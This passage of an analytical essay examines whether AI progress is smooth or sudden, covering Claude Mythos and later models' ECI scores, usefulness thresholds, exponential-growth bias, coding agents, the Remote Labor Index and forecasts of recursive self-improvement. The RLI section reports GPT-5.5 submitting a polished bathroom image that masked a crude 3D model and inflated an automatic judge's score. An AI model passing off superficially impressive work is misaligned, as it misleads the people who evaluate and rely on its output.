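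This dispute hardly affects the explanation for Mythos, because Anthropic built Mythos with help from weaker models. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI made research engineering around 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026. If this applied to all research work, progress would have been about 1.14 times as fast. Even a full year at that rate would put a model less than two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and AI had helped less in 2025. AI help may have contributed to the jump, but it could not have caused most of it unless Greenblatt's estimates are far too low.

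Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said AI had played no significant part in them. Outside reviewers received more detail, but the public cannot check this. When Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos had made major research contributions of its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought.

### What later models showed

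If Mythos began a faster trend, later Claude models should have moved further above the old trend line with each release. If it was a single jump, they should have stayed about the same distance above the line. If Anthropic brought forward gains it would have made later anyway, for example by increasing compute faster than it could sustain, the distance should have shrunk.

This table uses the line through the nine earlier Claude models. The Mythos row uses the estimates from *How good is Mythos?*, and the score for Fable 5.1 comes from a slightly different edition of the index.

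| Released | Model | ECI | Months ahead of earlier Claude trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (estimates) | 160.4 to 161.5 | 4 to 5 |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 0.1 |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 0.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 4.0 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | about 164 | 2.5 |

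Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the earlier Claude trend. Anthropic (2026) confirmed that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was the first successor to Mythos that outsiders could test. Anthropic describes it as the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 was four months ahead of the earlier Claude trend, with a 90% range of about one to seven months when counting only the uncertainty in its own score.

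By July, the ordinary Opus models had almost caught up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, but its ECI was less than a point lower. In September, Fable 5.1 was about two and a half months ahead of the old trend line.

These scores are hard to reconcile with a lasting change of slope. Fable 5.1 scored about 164. If Claude models had kept improving 1.86 times as fast as before, the successor to a model that scored 161 in April would have scored about 171 by September. At 4.28 times the old rate, it would have scored about 185.

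The industry's trend did not change either, since GPT-6 Astra was close to the existing line in early September. By then, Anthropic had been able to use Mythos in its research for at least five months, so any help from Mythos had not visibly accelerated progress on this index.

Cybersecurity scores also kept rising, but more slowly than they had with Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Epoch AI calls the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 modest. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal tests.

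A jump of a few months fits the Claude scores better than a faster trend does. Anthropic's lead over its earlier trend seems to have shrunk from four or five months to two or three, so some of the jump may have been progress that came earlier than it otherwise would have. But each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, or two and a half months of progress, so the lead may not have shrunk.

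## Why users and the public see leaps and stalls

Uneven release dates can make steady progress look jerky. But even people who get the same model on the same day disagree about how big a step it was, and a model can still cause a sensation when its abilities are hardly new. This is partly because a small improvement can make a model worth using for the first time, and because people are bad at judging exponential growth. A company can also change who has access to a model, how they use it and what they expect from it without improving the model much.

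### When a model becomes worth using

Suppose that a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Prompting a model and checking its work takes 40 minutes, and if the work is wrong, the user has to do the task by hand as well. The average time with the model is then 40 minutes plus 60 minutes multiplied by the failure rate:

| Success rate | Average time with the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 minutes | −10 minutes |
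| 60% | 64 minutes | −4 minutes |
| 70% | 58 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 52 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 14 minutes |

Using the model pays only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. A rise from 50% to 60% changes nothing for a sensible user, who does the task by hand either way, while a rise from 60% to 70% reverses the decision. In general, using the model saves time if

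success rate > time to prompt and check ÷ time by hand

The saving grows steadily with the success rate and is only two minutes at 70%. But people rarely retest a tool that didn't work for them. Somebody who gave up on a model at 50% and tries again at 90% goes from losing ten minutes per task to saving 14, without having seen the steps in between. Better models may also need less checking. If the success rate rises from 60% to 80% while prompting and checking fall from 40 minutes to 20, the average time per task drops from 64 minutes to 32.

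The threshold differs between people and jobs. A programmer with automatic tests might need only five minutes to prompt the model and check the result, so even a model that usually fails is worth trying. A company whose model answers customers directly has nobody to catch mistakes. A commenter on *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, put the success rate needed for such uses at 95% to 99.9%. Because thresholds vary so much, adoption across the economy may grow gradually. But people who do similar work with similar tools, as many programmers do, may cross the threshold within weeks of each other and all report a leap.

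*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because the chance of completing three such tasks in a row is only 12.5%. That is true if nobody checks the work between tasks. But if a person can prompt the model and check its work in an hour, and does the task themselves when the model fails, a 50% success rate cuts the average time from six hours to four. Kirgis and his colleagues also found that models had become much more accurate, but hardly more consistent when they repeated the same task. Users who can't tell which attempts will fail have to keep checking all of them, so a model still needs a high success rate to be useful to them.

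Models can improve a lot without users noticing if their work is still not good enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models partial marks for tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial by a researcher at Epoch AI, AI had failed every task. Yet when Hong tested newer models in November, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so a manager who only cared whether the work was good enough to use would have seen no progress.

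### How people misjudge exponential growth

In a classic experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of figures that grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year and asked them to estimate the value in the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, but 90% of the participants guessed less than half of that. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people do expect such a series to grow exponentially, but typically with less than a fifth of the true exponent, and showing them more of the series doesn't help.

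If a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every six months, it will be 16 hours in two years. Somebody who makes this error and uses a fifth of the true exponent would expect about an hour and three-quarters, and would probably think that AI had made an enormous leap.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested whether the way a chart is drawn affects people's forecasts. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they showed 122 volunteers 20 graphs of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. Half of the graphs had a linear vertical axis and half a logarithmic one, and the axis ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

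Participants generally guessed too low, even though they were living through a real epidemic. Their guesses were worst with a linear axis that went up to 10,000, which made the early growth look almost flat. With a logarithmic axis, they were about right for the slowest-growing epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the three fastest, the logarithmic axis helped much less, and mainly compared with the linear axis that went up to 10,000. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, so the sample may not represent the public.

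Charts of AI progress may have a similar effect. When a chart of time horizons uses a linear scale that fits the newest model, several years of earlier growth look like a nearly flat line. People who see such a chart for the first time may think that progress was negligible for years and then suddenly took off.

People can misjudge growth even in hindsight. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked participants in March 2020 how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. On average, participants described almost linear growth. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The strength of the bias varies with the person and the kind of question. In *Inverse statistics and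 misperception of exponential growth*, people extrapolated falling series much better than rising ones. When they saw a falling series as numbers, about a quarter of them extrapolated it correctly.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people make the same mistake about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that they may, but offers no experiment. The nearest evidence comes from *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compared how likely experts and the public thought various developments in AI were. Experts rated most of them as more likely than the public did, although they disagreed more among themselves. This gap could arise because the public underestimates exponential growth or because experts are too optimistic about their own field.

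The bias can matter only if the quantity people are judging grows exponentially. The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, so expecting it to grow linearly is not a mistake. Time horizons seem to have grown exponentially, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes this. The paper fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed the curve's steepest point. It was meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own. METR later estimated a much longer horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which is uncertain but hard to reconcile with the paper's curve.

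Exponential growth bias also can't explain why some launches disappoint, because people who underestimate growth should keep finding new models better than they expected.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

ChatGPT is the clearest example of a sensation that came more from wider access than from new abilities. OpenAI launched it at the end of November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Developers could already use other models from the series. For ChatGPT, OpenAI trained its model further on conversations, using people's rankings of alternative replies, and put it on a free website. By some estimates, it had 100 million users by January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

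The extra training made the model easier to talk to, so the leap partly reflected a real improvement. But most of the knowledge and skill that amazed people in December had existed for months. The number of users measured how many people had encountered a capable language model, often for the first time, not how quickly language models were improving.

The reaction to DeepSeek R1 had similar causes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released this reasoning model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it or use it for free. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17% in one day, reducing its market value by almost $600 billion. Many investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected.

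R1 did not set a record on the ECI. OpenAI's o1 had come out the month before, but only paying customers could use it, so R1 was the first reasoning model many people tried. The low training cost that alarmed investors had been public since December, when DeepSeek published a figure of about $5.6 million for the model on which it built R1. This figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

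R1 was an advance for open-weight models and lowered the price of reasoning, but it didn't surpass the most capable models of the time. The fall in Nvidia's shares reflected a change in investors' expectations of future spending on chips, so it is a poor measure of progress in AI. Those expectations could change overnight even if the technology had been improving steadily.

### GPT-5 and high expectations

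GPT-5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted the company "totally screwed up" the launch and had talked about investors becoming overexcited in bubbles. An MIT survey then reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. A sell-off in technology shares followed, and the S&P 500 index of American companies lost $1 trillion in value. Because so much bad news came at once, nobody can say how much of the fall GPT-5 caused. The survey is also better evidence of how companies were using AI than of whether the newest models were better.

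GPT-5 was close to the trend on the ECI but fell short of what people expected from its name. Many remembered the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and hoped for another like it. GPT-5 scored far above GPT-4, but most of that gain had already reached the public in models such as o1 and o3. Altman also said that the system that chose between quick and slower versions of GPT-5 had failed for part of its first day, making the model seem less capable than it was.

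People were talking about a stall at the end of a year in which, judging by the ECI, progress had been very fast. Kirgis nevertheless thinks it was reasonable that summer to believe progress had stalled. He cares most about what models can do in the world, and at the time they still got stuck easily when working on their own. If most of a year's progress takes place below the threshold of usefulness, usefulness can stall while test scores rise quickly.

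Companies add to the problem by promising big leaps. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* describes how OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "new class of intelligence", while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said recent progress had been surprisingly slow and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". That month, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record on the ECI by more than usual. Even a model slightly ahead of trend might have disappointed any users who took Pachocki's promise literally.

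### Coding agents

In the winter of 2025–2026, many programmers felt that coding agents had suddenly started to work. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read, edit and run a project's files on its own. The programmer Simon Willison describes the change in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). Before Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, he had to correct Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, so often that he wasn't sure it saved him any time. With Opus 4.5, its first attempt was usually right, and using it was clearly faster than doing the work himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models had a similar effect on its agent, Codex.

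The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. But in January 2026, he wrote that agents' share of his coding had risen from about 20% in November to about 80% in December.

The measured improvement was much smaller than this change in habits. Opus 4.5 scored about three points higher on the ECI than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, and did not set a record. Its time horizon was about twice that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. That growth was slightly faster than the trend since 2023.

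Willison's account fits the threshold explanation almost exactly, because working with the model went from about as fast as working by hand to clearly faster. Claude Code was already nine months old, so a new interface can't explain the change. The timing probably helped, since Willison notes that many people spent the December holidays trying out the new tools and were ready to use them for real work in January. The leap in usefulness was therefore real for programmers, although the model had improved by only a few months of ordinary progress.

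Kirgis saw the same pattern outside programming. In March 2026, he wrote that AI's ability to affect the world was growing dramatically faster, even if progress on some benchmarks had not sped up. Scores on tests of operating a computer had roughly doubled in six months. Agents could now answer emails and navigate clumsy office software, which had hardly been feasible before. They were still slow, but that matters less if an agent is cheap and can work for hours without getting stuck.

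Willison dates his second inflection point to June and July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 became available. He says models of this class can solve a problem by brute force if the user sets a goal and provides the right tools. When he asked Fable 5 to fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own tools to take screenshots and collect data from the page. In November, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a beep to within about 40 centimetres.

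Access affected when people noticed this leap. Anthropic's partners had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April. The public got Fable 5 in June, lost it after three days when the US government imposed export controls, and got it back on 1 July. Someone who started using Fable 5 in July might have dated the leap three months later than a partner did.

Willison's third inflection point came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games. In August, Fable 5 had made him a game that looked convincing but played badly. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, spent 12 hours testing and adjusting another game after he asked for it to be much more fun, and he found the result deeply entertaining. A month earlier, he had reassured an audience that people still had a role because fun games were hard to design. This evidence is weaker than his account of coding agents,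 because it depends largely on one person's taste and a few projects he saw at conferences.

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends. Willison uses the term more loosely, for a time when models became good enough for something new. Three such moments in a year don't require three changes in the rate of progress, because steady progress can cross any number of thresholds. Willison isn't sure whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth inflection point or just another incremental improvement, although he finds he gets far more done with it.

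### The alarm over METR's chart

By March 2026, METR's chart of time horizons was so popular that Thompson (2026) called it a meme in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*. He argued that a measure loses precision when it becomes a meme, because people read meanings into it that its makers never intended. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, also warned that people were reading too much into the chart.

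In May, METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview prompted many alarmed posts on social media. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, because it was too strong for METR's tasks. Marcus replied with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He accepted that Mythos was much better at coding than earlier models, but thought people were drawing conclusions about intelligence in general from a test of software tasks at a 50% success rate. The graph doesn't show, for instance, that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

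Marcus's point about the 50% bar matters more for how useful a model is than for how fast it is improving. He notes that METR's chart for an 80% success rate has the same general shape at a lower level. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, and horizons double every 129 days, models reach a given task length at 80% reliability about ten months after they reach it at 50%. By the same formula, 99% reliability would come nearly three years after 50%, but this is not a serious estimate because the formula doesn't account well for failures on easy tasks. Marcus is right that nobody had the data to say when models would become that reliable.

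The chart's recent growth looks even more sudden on a linear axis than on a logarithmic one. A commenter on his essay had blamed the alarm on the logarithmic scale, mistakenly claiming that a linear axis would show steady gains.

Marcus also thought people were too ready to assume the trend would continue. He compared them to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects the doubling to continue until it leaves for university. This is the opposite of the mistake in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment. People who look at a few numbers tend to underestimate exponential growth, but those who know a quantity has been doubling can extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

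### Marcus and the Remote Labor Index

Marcus also made a testable prediction that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests whether AI can do freelance work to a professional standard. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, describes it in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The test contains 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

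These are some of the results up to July 2026, with the number of projects calculated from the rates:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale AI's table has no score for Mythos, so Fable 5, the most closely related public model, has to stand in for it. Fable 5's score was below 20% but well above 10%, so Marcus's main forecast was right and his more pessimistic guess looks too low. Mythos Preview might have scored somewhat less than Fable 5, but Marcus also didn't know that the test conditions would improve.

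Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives Fable 5 a slightly different score of 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that this first result covered only 218 projects because the US export controls had interrupted the tests. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all 22 remaining projects.

The RLI also supports Marcus's view that METR's tasks are too narrow to represent work in general. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models were no more likely to fail projects that took professionals longer, so a time horizon would be meaningless for this kind of work. The winter's leap in coding also hardly showed up in the RLI. Opus 4.5, which changed how Willison worked, completed only four more projects than Sonnet 4.5. A programmer and a graphic designer could therefore have given opposite but truthful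 accounts of how much AI had improved that winter.

The best score is still low, but it rose from 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Some of this rise came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models in the table stronger software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, which was released only 12 days earlier. Both had the same kind of set-up, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because it costs more to run. The difference in their results is still independent support for Willison's second inflection point.

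The automation rate hides most of the earlier progress. Scale AI also compares models' work in pairs and uses the results to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Newer models consistently rated higher, even while almost none of their work was good enough for a client. A client who only accepted or rejected finished projects would have seen little change for months, then a rapid rise in acceptable work.

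Impressive-looking work can also make a model seem more capable than it is. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human reviewers. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a realistic picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed this, and people who judge new models by screenshots on social media run the same risk.

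Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on tests like the RLI to rise as models become more useful in practice, but warn that the projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can replace a profession. A model can be useful long before it can do that. If every project had the same chance of success, a freelancer with an 11.5-hour project would save time by trying a model with a 2.5% success rate only if prompting it and checking its work took less than 17 minutes. With a 15.8% success rate, the limit would be about an hour and 50 minutes.

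## What smooth or sudden progress means for forecasting

A forecaster who thinks progress is gradual extends the trend line and expects the next model to perform close to it. One who expects jumps usually starts from the same line, because they have nothing better, but assigns more probability to results far above it.

A sudden jump matters more than a wrong growth rate when forecasting the next release, but the growth rate matters more when planning several years ahead. If time horizons double every 131 days, a forecaster might expect models to reach a given horizon in 24 months. A jump of five months, about the size of Mythos's lead over earlier Claude models, would shorten that to 19 months, while a doubling time of 89 days would shorten it to 16. For a target only six months away, the same jump would bring the date forward by five months and the faster doubling by only two.

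### How past forecasts turned out

When Kwa and colleagues published METR's first extrapolation in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. On that trend, the best horizon in early February 2026 would have been about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was five hours. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but even a doubling time of four months would have given only about seven hours.

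In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and training much larger models. Expectations were high in general. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that OpenAI's first results for o3, in December 2024, far exceeded what people anticipated. Greenblatt thought the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes.

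Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer term. Progress was somewhat faster than the trend, without very large jumps, but the data also fitted a one-off bump with o3 followed by growth near the old rate. The paper forecasts a doubling time of about 170 days. It also lowers the probability that AI will be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

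A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. The objection looks reasonable in hindsight, since an eight-hour horizon arrived only six months later, with Opus 4.6. But Greenblatt's new forecast was not bad either. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's enlarged set of tasks, and doubling every 170 days would have raised that to about seven and a half hours by February. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher, at 12 hours, but the estimate's uncertainty interval was wide and seven and a half hours falls well inside it.

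*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred that year. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. When Kokotajlo's team graded the predictions for 2025, they estimated that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had described. At that rate, the events of two years in the scenario would take about three years.

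Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Its panel forecast a score of 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and the best model reached 33%. Naam (2026) doubts that progress is about to accelerate sharply, but accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

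Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts are unusually useful because they gave different odds on the same event. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

Yudkowsky had thought this outcome at least twice as likely as the other man had. Someone who had trusted their forecasts equally should therefore have raised their confidence in Yudkowsky modestly, from 50% to about 67%. The outcome is better evidence about the speed of progress than about jumps. Google DeepMind's systems had missed a gold medal by one point the year before, so AI did not go from failure to gold in a single step.

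One bold forecast is about to come due. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explained his doubts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Most of these forecasters went wrong by assuming too slow or too fast a rate over a year or more. None missed because one model suddenly arrived years ahead of the rest. The record therefore supports extending a trend line, but it also shows how easy it is to choose the wrong one. Greenblatt and METR's researchers looked at much the same data, and their forecasts missed in opposite directions.

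### Why averages are easier to forecast

Forecasts are usually more accurate for an average over many tasks than for a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used the scores of smaller models to predict those of models trained with ten times the compute. His predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks.

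Averaging helps because some tasks turn out easier than expected and others harder, so the errors partly cancel. If the typical error on one task is s, the number of tasks is n and the correlation between errors on different tasks is ρ, then

error of the average ≈ s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors on single tasks were 18 points each and independent, the error of an average over 23 tasks would be about 3.8 points. Owen's error of 6 points for the average would correspond to a correlation of about 0.07 between the errors on different tasks. This estimate is rough because his 18-point figure covers more than those 23 tasks. With that correlation, the error of the average would still be almost 5 points however many tasks one added.

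The error that remains after averaging over many tests comes from changes that affect many tasks at once, such as a new training method. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and programming together in 2024, so a forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted scores that were too low, even after averaging over more tests.

Forecasts of averages can be good as long as the method stays roughly the same. GPT-6 Astra's overall score on the ECI was close to the trend. But the model did much better on the mathematics version of the index than on the software version, so a good forecast of its overall score would not have predicted its mathematics score well.

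Luck in training may make some of the uncertainty about a narrow skill impossible to remove. This is a problem for anyone worried about a specific danger. A company could know that the next model will probably gain two points on the ECI and still not know whether that model will be able to break into a power station's computers.

### How a date moves with the slope

Suppose a forecaster starts from METR's 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and wants to know when models will reach 160 hours, or four 40-hour working weeks. The calculation is

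time needed = doubling time × log₂(160 ÷ 16) = doubling time × 3.32

The answer depends on which doubling time one chooses, so the table uses METR's figures for models since 2024, since 2023 and since 2019. The last column assumes the true figure was 32 hours, because 16 hours was only a lower limit.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 160 hours | Date reached from 16 hours | Date reached from 32 hours |
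|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 296 days | Late January 2027 | End of October 2026 |
| 131 days | 435 days | Mid-June 2027 | Early February 2027 |
| 196 days | 651 days | Mid-January 2028 | Early July 2027 |

The choice of slope moves the date by almost a year. For a target of 1,600 hours, the gap would be almost two years, because every extra doubling widens it. A jump that doubles the starting value brings the date forward by exactly one doubling time, however distant the target is, so the longer the forecast, the less a jump matters compared with an error in the slope.

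Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add about seven months at the fastest rate and 15 at the slowest, if the 80% horizon is again a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

All of these dates depend on steady exponential growth, which METR's data can't confirm. An honest forecaster would therefore give a range of dates and state the assumption behind each end.

### AI that speeds up AI research

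The most discussed reason to expect a future break in the trend is that AI could speed up its own development. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine smarter than people could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Researchers already use AI heavily. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others think it is more like the earlier switch to modern programming languages or spreadsheets.

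Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is

r × e × k > 1

- r is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is high if a model needs little training compute to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
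- e is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the ECI. Here, research effort includes the work of AI systems as well as people and compute.
- k links efficiency back to ability. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.

The condition therefore holds if e is more than about 0.15. At that value, each one-point gain raises research effort by 15%, which eventually raises efficiency by 15% and so adds about one more point.

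To estimate the real value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos made them four times as productive, and spreading that increase over 16 points gives about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

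Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55, the increase is less than 3% a point, and the loop would have to be five or six times as strong to sustain itself. Naam roughly agrees, putting it at 5 to 10 times as strong. He expects AI to keep improving far faster than almost any other technology, but he thinks ideas are getting harder to find and companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace.

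The obvious weakness of these estimates is that the loop may be getting stronger. Todd notes that in February 2026 Anthropic's researchers said Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times at the mean. Two months later, they said Mythos, which scored about six points higher on the ECI, made them four times as productive. That would be an increase of 12% per ECI point from the February median, or 8% from the mean. Todd distrusts such surveys because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Still, at 12% the loop would not be far below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing it soon.

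A loop below the threshold can also speed up progress as long as companies keep adding people and chips. If the product s = r × e × k stays constant, the model's equations imply that algorithmic efficiency eventually grows 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast as it would without the loop. Greenblatt's estimate gives an s of about 0.18 and growth 1.2 times as fast, while the fourfold estimate gives 0.56 and 2.3 times as fast. An s of 0.9 would make growth ten times as fast. As with Yudkowsky's reactor, a small change in s affects growth most just below the threshold.

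Even if the loop did cross the threshold, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training overall 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it could more than double overall efficiency. By their figures, a doubling would add about 4.5 ECI points, or four months of progress at 14 points a year. A spurt of that size would look like a jump on a chart, but a forecaster who saw only the first few months might easily mistake it for a permanent change of slope.

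The acceleration might also be confined to work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. Other limits include the compute needed for experiments, a shortage of good data, and algorithms that bring their full benefit only in larger training runs. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This increase shows how much researchers rely on the models, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

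Forecasts about AI speeding up its own development differ widely, partly because people define the event differently. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of more than 60% that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

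### The warning from Hinton, Bengio and others

Clark also wrote a paper, published on 28 September 2026, with 21 others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they think automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but companies could run millions of copies of an AI researcher.

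Their evidence includes Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. They also cite extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggesting that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The paper's most dramatic figure depends on full automation happening first. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) explains that, in some models, progress becomes ten times as fast within a year and a half of that point, so a year's progress would take about five weeks. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) gives the same figures without the condition, which makes them sound like a forecast for early 2028.

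Exame also reports that training a large model takes three months or more. If that remained true while progress ran at ten times the present rate, the field would make more than two years of today's progress during a single training run. Unless companies made most of the gains by improving existing models, the public would see very large jumps between new ones.

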